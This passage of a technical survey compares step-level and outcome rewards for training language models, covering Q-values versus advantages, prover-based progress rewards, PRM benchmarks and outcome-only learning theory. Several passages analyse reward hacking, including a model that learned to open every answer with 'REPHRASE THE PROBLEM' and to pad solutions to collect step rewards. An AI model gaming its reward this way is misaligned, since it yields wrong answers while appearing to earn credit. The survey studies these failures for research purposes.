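The zeros for GRM follow from its definition, since subtracting the average leaves only the reward for a correct answer. The audit therefore confirms that raw step labels can reward the wrong solutions, but it doesn't show whether a model would learn better with GRM or ADOPS, because it ranks existing solutions without training a model.

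In the 2025 paper, Forbes and colleagues tested how well agents learn with these methods in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where players must explore for a long time before earning any points. An uncorrected exploration bonus distorts play because agents seek out danger for its novelty. Yet ADOPS was the only correction that did better than the uncorrected bonus. GRM and two related corrections, which all preserve the optimal policy, did no better because they made learning harder.

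## Which estimates of future success can safely serve as step rewards?

Many step scores estimate how likely an answer is to end well once the model has written a given step. Developers like these estimates because they require no human labels. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, describe the usual procedure. A policy $\mu$ writes $M$ completions from the end of step $k$, a program checks their final answers, and the share of correct ones is the estimate:

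$$\hat{Q}^{\mu}(s_{k-1}, a_k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} R\big(x, y^{(j)}\big)$$

Here $s_{k-1}$ is the text before the step, $a_k$ is the step, and $y^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th completed response. The share estimates the step's Q-value, the expected final reward if $\mu$ finishes the response.

Estimating a step's chance of success by sampling completions takes a lot of computation. Xiong and colleagues sampled 16 completions per step, which took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs with a 7-billion-parameter model. The estimates are still noisy. If half of all completions succeed, an estimate from 16 of them is typically off by 12.5 percentage points. The common yes-or-no label requires only one success, so a step from which just 5% of completions succeed has a 56% chance of being labeled good.

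### Position and progress

A trainer can use these estimates to reward each step by its Q-value or by its advantage, which is the change in expected reward that the step brings about. Using the Q-value rewards the model for being in a promising position, while using the advantage rewards progress. Both rewards come from the same samples, but their totals are very different.

Let $V^{\mu}(x, y_{\le k})$ be the expected final reward after step $k$ if $\mu$ finishes the response. If the only reward comes at the end, this is also the Q-value of step $k$, and for a finished response it equals $R(x,y)$. Over a response with $K$ steps, the totals are

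$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} A^{\mu}_k = R(x,y) - V^{\mu}(x), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} Q^{\mu}_k = R(x,y) + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} V^{\mu}(x, y_{\le k})$$

The advantages sum to the sequence reward minus a constant for the prompt, so replacing the sequence reward with them passes the added-return test, with or without a KL penalty. Summing the Q-values counts the expected success again at every intermediate step.

Suppose $\mu$ chooses with equal probability between a one-step answer with reward 1 and a three-step answer with reward 0.6. The expected reward at the prompt is then 0.8. The first step of the longer answer determines its reward, so each of its steps has a Q-value of 0.6.

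| Answer | Q-values | Their sum | Advantages | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, worth 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Three steps, worth 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | −0.2, 0, 0 | −0.2 |

The Q-values sum to 1.8 for the longer, worse answer and 1 for the better one. The advantages sum to 0.4 more for the better answer, which is exactly the difference between the two rewards. Adding a fourth step that changed nothing to the longer answer would raise its summed Q-values by another 0.6 and leave its summed advantages the same. At $\beta = 0.1$, using Q-values as step rewards multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 3,000, while using advantages divides them by 55.

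### The same result for any environment

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that advantages are safe in general, including in environments with random transitions. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\mu$,

$$J_{A^{\mu}}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of $\pi$ and $J_{A^{\mu}}(\pi)$ is its expected total when each step earns its advantage under $\mu$. Since $J(\mu)$ does not depend on $\pi$, both objectives have the same best policy. It makes no difference whether $\mu$ is good or bad. Their Theorem 6 extends this result to advantages that a model has learned imperfectly. (DPO's implicit token rewards are also advantages, but their values include the KL penalty.)

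Theorem 7 shows that Q-values do not have this guarantee. In its example, an agent first goes left or right and then chooses between two options. The options give rewards of 1 and 0 on the left, and 2/3 and 1/2 on the right. The policy $\mu$ goes left and would take the worse option on either side, so it earns 0 but would earn 1/2 if it went right.

| Path | Actual reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
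|---|---|---|---|
| Left, better option | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Left, worse option | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, better option | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Right, worse option | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy that maximizes summed Q-values goes right and earns 2/3, which is 1/3 less than the best policy earns. Path length can't explain the gap, because every path has two steps. Going left has a low Q-value only because $\mu$ would choose badly afterwards, but summing Q-values penalizes going left even for a policy that would choose well. The theorem is that at least one such environment exists, so Q-values can still work well in others.

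The guarantee for advantages also holds only if the advantages are summed over the whole path. An agent that simply took the step with the higher advantage would go right, since 1/2 is more than 0.

### Why measure progress under another policy?

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) keeps the outcome reward and adds advantages to it. It measures these advantages under a separate policy, the prover, and trains a process advantage verifier (PAV) to predict them.

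If training summed exact advantages with weight $\alpha$, the total reward would be

$$R(x,y) + \alpha\big(R(x,y) - V^{\mu}(x)\big) = (1+\alpha)\,R(x,y) - \alpha V^{\mu}(x)$$

Like the double counting in ABC, this only rescales the reward. With a KL penalty, that has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $1+\alpha$. In the example with responses A, B and C and $\beta = 1$, setting $\alpha = 5$ would raise the optimal probability of A, the best response, from 0.51 to 0.95.

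Setlur and colleagues do not sum the prover's advantages, however. Their update weights each step by

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, which they call the base policy. The first term includes everything that follows the step, but the second covers only the step itself. Jia and colleagues offer Theorem 6 as a guarantee for this approach, but it does not apply to this update. In their own example, suppose that $\pi$ already takes the better second option. With $\alpha = 1$, going left gets a weight of 1 + 0 = 1, and going right gets 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6, so the update favors the worse step. Setlur and colleagues used $\alpha = 5$ for their smaller model and 3 for the larger one, which would make this preference stronger.

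The method allows the prover some influence because the base policy's own advantages add no information. If the prover is the base policy, the extra term only multiplies the usual update by $1+\alpha$. A prover that almost always fails doesn't help either, since its chance of success stays near zero after every step. A prover that almost always succeeds can recover even from a step that merely restates the question, so its advantages are also close to zero.

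One way to build a prover in between is to let the base policy make $K$ attempts and count a success if any of them is correct. If the base policy succeeds with probability $Q$ after a step, this "best-of-$K$" prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$. The table compares two possible next steps:

| Base policy's chance of success after each step | Gap for the base policy | Gap for best-of-4 | Gap for best-of-32 |
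|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 10 points | 29 points | 19 points |
| 50% and 70% | 20 points | 5 points | 0 points |

Best-of-4 nearly triples the gap when the base policy performs poorly, but removes most of it when the base policy performs well. In Setlur and colleagues' search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, best-of-4 outperformed both best-of-2 and best-of-32.

### Which provers help?

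Setlur and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 gives two conditions for a helpful prover. Its advantages should vary widely among the steps that the base policy takes, and they should not conflict too much with the base policy's own advantages. The published proof reverses a sign when it combines two formulas, and the first condition depends on that sign. A direct calculation with $\alpha = 1$ and a small learning rate $\eta$ gives the immediate gain from updating the policy at a state $s$:

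$$\eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\,A^{\mu}(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

The first term comes from the outcome reward alone, and the prover adds the second, which is positive if the prover and the base policy tend to favor the same steps. In that case, larger differences between the prover's advantages increase the gain, so the first condition is partly right. But if the base policy fails equally often after every available step, $A^{\pi}$ is zero and the prover adds no immediate gain, however clearly it distinguishes the steps.

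The prover may still help later by steering the base policy towards a step from which the prover sometimes succeeds. The base policy can then learn to finish from there. This fits Setlur and colleagues' view that the main benefit is better exploration.

They tested the method on MATH with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with PAVs raised test accuracy by more than 7% over training with outcome rewards alone and needed roughly a sixth as many samples. The best prover for both sizes was the 2-billion-parameter model from before reinforcement learning. The policies it helped train soon became stronger than it was, so the gains can't come simply from copying a stronger model. In search, too, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for the 27-billion-parameter model than the larger model was for itself.

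When Setlur and colleagues replaced the prover's advantages with its Q-values, the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, it restated the question, gave the right formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

The cause differs from the one in Theorem 7. This update credits a step only with its own prover term, so Q-values and advantages differ by the same amount for every possible next step. Exact updates over all of those steps would give the same result with either one, but training uses only a few sampled steps. Restating the problem leaves a capable prover's chance of success high, so that step gets a large Q-value whenever the model tries it, even though its advantage is close to zero.

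### Smaller gains in later work

*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping group of researchers, applies the idea to models that reason at length before answering. It divides the reasoning into blocks, each of which may try a new approach or check an earlier one. The prover is the same model, forced to stop reasoning and answer at once. A block receives a bonus if it makes the prover's answer more likely to be correct.

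The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model, 1.5 billion parameters | Before training (%) | Outcome rewards only (%) | With progress bonus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | 47.1 |

The bonus adds about one point in each case. Qu and colleagues describe this as two to three times the gain from outcome rewards, which is true, but the ratio is large partly because those gains were small. Both starting models had already benefited from reinforcement learning, directly or through a teacher, so they had less room to improve. Models trained with the bonus were also about 1.5 times as token-efficient as those trained on outcome rewards. A length penalty, by contrast, lowered DeepScaleR's average accuracy to 50.8%.

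Xiong and colleagues tested progress as a label for training judges, models that decide whether a reasoning step is sound. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step, their 7-billion-parameter judge scored 53.8 with labels based on Q-values alone and 61.9 with labels that also took progress into account. At 1.5 billion parameters, adding progress slightly lowered the score, from 36.1 to 34.8. When the larger judges guided a search by rejecting bad steps, adding progress made less difference, raising accuracy from 61.9% to 63.2%. Progress labels can therefore improve judges, but these experiments do not test whether a policy would learn to exploit the judge's scores.

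### When errors add up

In practice, trainers have only estimates of advantages. Theorem 6 limits the damage from errors in them. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy that results from training on learned advantages, then

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2H\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}} + \varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, and $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the mean squared error of the learned advantages on the data. $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy could visit a step more often than that step appears in the data. The last term, $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$, accounts for any failure to find the best policy for the learned reward.

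Jia and colleagues print $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ outside the square root, but they define it as a mean squared error, and with that definition their proof puts it inside, as above. With ten steps, $C = 4$ and a typical error of 0.01, $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is 0.0001 and the first term is 0.4, whereas the printed version would give 0.004.

For text, even the corrected bound guarantees little. For any partial response, some policy could write it with certainty, so $C$ is at least the number of possible partial responses divided by $H$, an enormous number. The learned advantages can therefore be accurate on ordinary solutions but far too high on some strange text that the policy finds during training.

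Errors in directly predicted advantages do not telescope. If the prediction for step $k$ is off by $e_k$, the total becomes

$$R(x,y) - V^{\mu}(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k$$

If a model overrates every step by 0.02, a 50-step solution gains a full point, as much as a correct answer usually earns, so this is another way of rewarding longer solutions.

A trainer can avoid the problem by predicting values instead of advantages. The trainer rewards each step with the change in $\hat V$, a single fixed predictor of success, and uses the actual reward in place of the last prediction. Errors in the intermediate predictions then cancel, as they do in RED, and the step rewards sum to $R(x,y) - \hat V(x)$. If the trainer keeps the last prediction instead of the actual reward, the error in that prediction stays in the sum.

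The cancellation also requires training to add up the rewards across steps. Setlur and colleagues compute advantages as differences between predicted values, but their update credits each step only with its own difference. If a position is overrated, the step leading to it therefore gets too much credit, and the opposite error on the next step does not correct this.

When we estimate future success by sampling new completions at every step, the errors don't cancel within a single response. They do average out over many responses, because the share of correct completions matches the true chance of success on average. A trained predictor repeats the same mistakes, which gives the policy time to learn to exploit them.

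### A frozen predictor of length

The same construction works for predictions that have nothing to do with success. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, train a model to predict how much text is still to come. Every token before the end token costs $1-\gamma$, and later costs count for less, so with $n$ tokens left the value is

$$-(1-\gamma^{n})$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this value is −0.63 when 100 tokens remain, −0.10 when 10 remain, and 0 at the end. The model learns to predict it from sampled responses, which need no labels.

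Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways to use a prediction of a response's remaining length in reinforcement learning. Adding a per-token penalty to the reward makes short answers part of the goal. A developer can instead use the prediction as a potential $\Phi$ that is zero at the end token. A token that makes the response likely to end sooner then receives a higher reward, but this does not shift the optimal policy toward short answers, even if the predictions are poor.

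They note, as Wu and colleagues do, that the return and the shaping reward must use the same discount. Combining this shaping reward with the usual undiscounted return would have an odd result. If the predictor knew the remaining length exactly, every token would earn

$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = -\gamma(1-\gamma^{n-1}) + (1-\gamma^{n}) = 1-\gamma$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a response of 500 tokens would receive 5 points and one of 1,000 tokens would receive 10, so a signal meant to mark progress towards the end would reward the model for continuing to write. Using $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ instead removes the problem without changing the predictor.

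Zhang and colleagues also recommend freezing the predictor, since the standard guarantee assumes a fixed potential. Freezing is the simplest choice, but the added-return test allows updates between batches. If one version scores every response to a prompt in a batch from start to finish, those responses all receive the same added total. Changing versions partway through a response would make the totals differ.

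They did not train any policy this way, so it remains unknown whether the shaping would speed up learning. Ng and colleagues recommend expected future reward as the potential, and remaining length is a poor substitute for it when a short answer is as likely to be wrong as a long one.

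## Does rewarding each step work better than rewarding the final result?

Developers use step scores to choose among finished answers, to train a model by reinforcement learning, and to get sound reasoning as well as right answers. Results for one use are weak evidence about the others. A process reward model can be good at picking solutions and still work badly as a training reward. A model can also reach right answers through wrong steps, so its accuracy doesn't show whether its reasoning is sound.

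### Choosing among finished answers

The best-known evidence for step-level feedback involves no reinforcement learning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a fixed model write many solutions to each MATH problem and a reward model pick one. Human labelers gave about 800,000 positive, negative or neutral labels to the steps of 75,000 solutions. A process reward model (PRM), fine-tuned from GPT-4 on these labels, scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct.

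This PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It clearly beat majority voting and an outcome reward model (ORM), which reads the whole solution but learns only from whether the final answer was right. On 234 recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the PRM was right 72.9% of the time, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

This comparison was not fair because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The PRM's training data deliberately included many convincing wrong solutions, while the ORM had about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labelers. Step labels still worked better at every dataset size. The labels stopped at the first mistake, so the only extra information they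 gave was the location of that mistake.

In another version, the large PRM gave a single label to each whole solution. Training on these labels worked better than training on a check of the final answer, which also accepts solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. So some of the PRM's advantage over answer checking came from more accurate labels, and the rest came from locating the mistake.

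*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage for models that use tools. The benchmark has 485 questions that require several dependent tool calls, such as a web search followed by a calculation in Python. PRMs ranked a correct attempt first more often than ORMs did, by 19% for attempts from a base model and by 11% for attempts from a fine-tuned one.

The advantage does not seem to extend to all subjects. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained ORMs and PRMs from the same base models. In mathematics, where people had labeled the steps, an ordinary PRM beat an ordinary ORM, as in the earlier work. Across 14 subjects, including law and health, the two were about equal. The best verifier overall was an ORM that first writes out its own check of the solution and then gives a single verdict. A PRM that writes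 out a verdict on each step did worst. Writing out checks is slow, though, and the best verifier took about 100 times as long per solution as the ordinary models.

Lee and colleagues attribute the PRMs' weaker results partly to errors in the step labels, which came from a language model because human labels are expensive to collect outside mathematics. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the human labels in the mathematics data, the ordinary PRM performed much worse.

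Long solutions cause a second problem. The ordinary PRM judged a solution by its lowest step score, which, as in PURE, penalizes long solutions whenever the PRM makes mistakes. PRMs are also usually trained on data that marks every step after the first mistake as wrong, so they tend to reject solutions that recover. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, and PRMs did particularly poorly on these.

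Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer wants. A developer who needs the right answer should accept a solution that corrects its own mistake. But some of these solutions may have reached the right answer by luck, and a developer who needs a valid proof should reject those.

### Training on step scores

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known account of abandoning PRMs in reinforcement learning. The company trained its R1-Zero model with rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. The model's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

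DeepSeek-AI tried PRMs and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, checking whether a step is correct is difficult, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned PRM is vulnerable to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process. The company still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search. It published no figures for its PRM runs and said its failures did not prove the approach unworkable.

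Developers still face much the same choice. *VeriGate* (2026) describes answer checks as reliable but sparse, and PRM scores as dense but prone to bias and hacking. The results in the previous sections are mixed. PRM scores added little once Gao and colleagues had stopped the padding, but Setlur and colleagues got larger gains by rewarding progress.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, avoided a learned PRM altogether. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their process reward was the share of a response's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. They also tried three mixtures of this reward with a reward for the correct answer:

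| Reward | Test accuracy (%) | Responses with valid reasoning (%) | Average difference in length from the reference (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.1 | 56 | 3.0 |
| Answer only | 53.8 | 40 | 3.6 |
| 10% process, 90% answer | 49.3 | not reported | not reported |
| 50% process, 50% answer | 57.4 | not reported | not reported |
| 90% process, 10% answer | 61.1 | 60 | 3.5 |
| Process only | 63.7 | 22 | 6.5 |

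Process rewards raised accuracy by 10 points over answer rewards. They changed the objective by giving partial credit, but each response received a single process reward, and GRPO gave every token the same credit for it. The gain therefore does not show that rewarding each step as it appears helps.

Partial credit can help a weak model a great deal. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question, here five, and provides no training signal if they all get the same reward. If the model solves a question 10% of the time, all five attempts fail 59% of the time. An answer reward is then zero for every attempt, but a process reward can still score a nearly correct attempt above one that is far off. A stronger model would need this help less.

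The process reward also overlapped heavily with the answer reward, since the last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the answer. The dip at 10% process reward is harder to explain. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two signals conflict, but they report only one result for each reward, so the dip may reflect variation between training runs.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) also found that step information helped. It trained models on logic problems and varied how much of the reward depended on matching a known reasoning trace. Training that rewarded only the answer made the models worse at abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some observations. Giving the trace a weight of just 0.2 restored their performance. Both studies used reference solutions, so they show that it helps to know the right steps in advance. They don't address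 DeepSeek-AI's objections, which concern steps a model must judge for itself.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

If the goal is sound reasoning, a step reward is supposed to change the optimal policy. When training rewards only the answer, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, two correct responses to the same prompt get the same reward, even if one is sound and the other reached the answer by luck. The optimal policy therefore keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model. If 20% of the reference model's correct responses to a prompt contain bad reasoning, so do 20% of the optimal policy's, however small $\beta$ is.

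Adding 0.3 to the reward of responses with sound reasoning would multiply their odds by about 20 at $\beta = 0.1$, reducing the share with bad reasoning from 20% to about 1%. This bonus correctly fails the added-return test, which checks whether a bonus preserves the original objective. Here the objective needed to change because it didn't account for whether the reasoning was sound.

In practice, training on answers may still improve reasoning, because a model that learns sound methods on some problems can apply them to others. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this happens by training a large language model on GSM8K and having people check the reasoning in responses whose final answer was correct.

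| Training | Wrong final answers (%) | Bad reasoning among correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human-written solutions | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5 | 19.8 |

Both models answered by majority vote over several attempts. They got nearly the same share of answers wrong, but the model trained on final answers had bad reasoning behind its correct answers almost twice as often. This comparison does not isolate the effect of step rewards, because the other model learned by imitating whole human solutions and received no rewards.

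Adding learned reward models lowered both kinds of error, to 12.7% and 3.4% in the best systems. Some of these were outcome reward models (ORMs), which are trained only on whether the final answer is correct. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORMs' judgments still resembled human step labels, probably because checking the steps is a good way to predict whether the answer is right. When Lee and colleagues later replaced a solution's intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, their ORMs judged it less accurately, so these ORMs had also been using more than the final answer.

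A process reward does not guarantee sound reasoning either. In the table from Palandye and colleagues, the model trained only on process rewards has the highest accuracy but the lowest share of valid reasoning, although they write in their abstract that process rewards improved step validity. They checked reasoning on only 45 questions. This model gave 10 valid responses, which could differ by chance from the answer-only model's 18 but is clearly fewer than the 27 from the 90% mixture. The process reward counted matching calculations, and a response can contain many of these along with contradictions and unnecessary steps.

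Preference training has a similar case in which changing the objective is the purpose. Wu, Hu and colleagues introduced Fine-Grained RLHF in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). For long answers to questions, they trained three reward models that score different qualities at different densities. One looks for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text in each part of a sentence, another for factual errors in each sentence, and the third judges the completeness of the whole answer. With weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the total reward is

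$$w_1 \sum_{i} R_{\text{rel}}(i) + w_2 \sum_{j} R_{\text{fact}}(j) + w_3\, R_{\text{comp}}$$

where $i$ runs over the parts of sentences and $j$ over the sentences. The first two scores are +1 for text without the error and −1 for text with it.

The weights let developers choose the kind of answer they want. For example, lowering the weight on relevance produced longer answers. In a human evaluation, answers from a model trained with this design contained fewer factual errors than answers from a model trained on one overall preference score. But each additional flawless sentence raises the first two sums, so the design risks rewarding padding, as other summed step scores do. The total reflects what people want only if the completeness score and the weights are right.

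Wu, Hu and colleagues also trained a model to write less toxic text, using sentence rewards that left the objective unchanged. The reward for each sentence was the text's toxicity score before the sentence was added minus its score afterward. These rewards add up to a constant minus the toxicity of the full response. The comparison run gave the same total, apart from the constant, as a single reward at the end. The toxicity score on test prompts was 0.19 before training, 0.13 with one reward at the end and 0.08 with sentence rewards. Earlier feedback therefore seems to have helped without changing the optimal policy.

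### How much can outcome data teach?

In theory, step rewards may be unnecessary for learning a good policy. Jia and colleagues compare two datasets of the same attempts. One records the reward for every step, and the other records only the total. Their Theorem 1 concerns the second dataset. A learner chooses, from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate step-reward functions that includes the true one, the function $\hat r$ whose totals best fit the $n$ recorded totals. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

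$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

As before, $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward and $H$ is the number of steps. The learner's estimate of that reward is $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio of how often the policy takes an action in a given state to how often the dataset does. The number of samples needed grows with $H^3$, so doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data. Outcome data are as good as step data up to this "polynomial factor".

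The result is surprising because errors in the fitted step rewards could cancel in the totals. Suppose the fitted reward is 0.2 too high for one option at step 3 and 0.2 too low for another at step 8. Attempts that contain both options then have the right total. But if the data also contain attempts with only one of them, those totals will be wrong, and the learner will detect the errors. The proof relies on this kind of mixing, where many beginnings lead to the same state and combine with many endings.

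Text allows much less mixing, because each partial response contains its own history. Consider a dataset of random choices over 20 steps, with two options at each step. If the state is only the number of the current step, as on a simple production line, each option appears half the time and $C(\pi)$ is at most 2. If the state includes all earlier choices, the last state identifies the whole path. A given path appears about once in a million attempts, so $C(\pi)$ can reach $2^{20}$, or about a million. In discussing DPO, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for a model that writes token by token, coverage of states and actions essentially becomes coverage of whole responses.

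A KL penalty makes this problem more manageable. The optimal policy raises the reference model's probability of any response by a factor of at most $e^{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/\beta}$. If the data come from the reference model and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's coverage coefficient is therefore at most about 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$, regardless of response length. But a learner also has to avoid policies that look good only because the data don't cover them. Jia and colleagues show that some algorithms can do this when the data cover only the optimal policy, by using pessimistic estimates wherever the data leave uncertainty.

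Theorem 1 applies to previously collected data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a learner that gathers its own data. If a single dataset could cover all the policies under consideration reasonably well, total rewards are again almost as good as step rewards.

Their Theorem 4 gives exceptions, which are two-step problems whose rewards depend on $d$ unknown numbers. To reach a given accuracy, a learner needs on the order of $d^2$ attempts with step rewards, but exponentially many in $d$ if it sees only the total. With only the total, these problems are as hard as a known search problem in which nearly every choice earns the same reward, so the rewards don't reveal the right direction until the learner happens to come close. This does not contradict the positive result, because no small dataset can cover so many possible choices.

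The form of the feedback matters as well. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides an attempt of $H$ steps into $m$ segments and gives feedback on each. If the feedback is the segment's total reward, using more segments hardly speeds up learning. If it is only a yes or no, the bounds on lost reward depend on

$$e^{H r_{\max}/(2m)}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a step. With 20 steps and $r_{\max} = 1$, this factor is about 22,000 for one segment and 7.4 for five. A likely reason is that once the total is high or low enough to make the verdict nearly certain, the verdict reveals little about how high or low it is. Preferences and answer checks are both yes-or-no feedback, so intermediate verdicts may help them more than Theorem 1 suggests.

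All of these results are about how fast a learner can find a policy that scores well on a given reward. They do not cover cases where a person marks a step as unsound even though the final answer is correct, because that label adds information the outcome does not contain.

### Why early steps leave a weak signal

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Jia and colleagues, proving that outcomes can reveal almost nothing about early steps. His model groups partial solutions by meaning, so that two phrasings of the same claim count as one state. Later steps then blur the difference between a good early step and a bad one, because both can lead to the same states. Suppose each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of a statistical measure of this difference, which starts at $\Delta^2$. If $k$ steps remain before the end, telling the good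 step from the bad one with a fixed reliability requires a number of outcomes proportional to at least

$$\frac{1}{\eta^{k}\,\Delta^2}$$

The number of outcomes needed to judge a step reliably grows exponentially with $k$, the step's distance from the end. For a given number of outcomes, steps farther from the end than a critical horizon therefore can't be judged reliably. With $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million outcomes, the horizon is about 110 steps for $\eta = 0.9$ and 32 steps for $\eta = 0.7$.

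Emadi says his setting falls outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues because coverage worsens exponentially with the number of steps. Coverage does worsen this way for raw text, but his bound does not depend on it. The signal fades even in his two-state example, where both states appear often in ordinary data.

The two results are compatible mainly because they measure different things. Emadi asks whether a learner can tell a good step from a bad one, while Jia and colleagues ask how much reward the learner loses. In Emadi's model, a step becomes hard to judge because it hardly affects the outcome. At the critical horizon for a million outcomes, replacing a good step with a bad one changes the chance of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. For $\eta = 0.9$, the effects of all earlier steps add up to at most about 1 percentage point. Getting those steps wrong therefore matters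 little to a developer who cares only about final answers, but it does matter to one who cares about sound reasoning.

The first steps of a response may also matter more as training progresses. If the current policy fails whatever it writes first, outcomes can't show which opening is better, even if a more capable policy would succeed after only one of them. The bound applies to one fixed policy at a time, so it doesn't rule out learning the later steps before the earlier ones.

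Emadi also discusses tasks in which a single wrong step ruins the result, but the signal doesn't have to fade as described in those tasks. Suppose a model gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time. It succeeds 37% of the time after a correct first step and never after a wrong one, so about ten attempts are enough to tell the two apart. At 90% per step, it would succeed only about 3 times in 100,000 even after a correct first step. Outcomes would provide little information because the model would almost always fail, so starting with easier problems or giving partial credit would be better.

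If rewarding only the final result is not enough, a developer can label just some of the intermediate steps. Emadi shows that evenly spaced checks are best when every step degrades the signal equally. In the example with a horizon of 32 steps, a 100-step solution needs at least three intermediate checks.

### Learning to judge steps from outcomes alone

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that outcome labels can also teach a model to judge steps. They trained verifiers, which check solutions written by other models. Their method, TIPS, has the verifier write out its reasoning, then label each step, and finally the whole solution, as right or wrong. The reward depends only on the final label, but when that label is correct, GRPO reinforces everything the verifier wrote.

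On ProcessBench, this training used 3,200 solutions with outcome labels and raised the score for finding the first wrong step from 63.8 to 77.7 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and from 60.3 to 85.2 for the version that reasons at length before answering. An implicit PRM, which derives step scores from log-ratios, scored 26.7 with the Instruct model and the same data, and 41.5 with about 60 times as much data. Outcome labels apparently help much more when used to train a verifier's written reasoning than when used to train log-ratio scores.

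The gains were smaller and less consistent for agents that use tools. Fan and colleagues trained three verifiers and tested how often each found the first wrong action in four kinds of tasks. Accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve cases, by between 0.8 and 17.2 percentage points. In the other case, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 53.6% when judging agents on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several sources. Its average over the four tasks still rose from 41.5% to 46.0%.

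Fan and colleagues' analysis suggests when this kind of training should fail. They derive a lower bound on how much the verifier's written reasoning reveals about which steps are correct:

$$\text{information about the steps} \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

$D$ is whether the solution is correct, $R$ is what the verifier has computed before it starts writing, and $Y$ is the list of true step labels. The first term is how uncertain the outcome still is at that point. The second depends on the verifier's error rate $P_e$, and the third is how uncertain the outcome would remain if the verifier were given every true step label.

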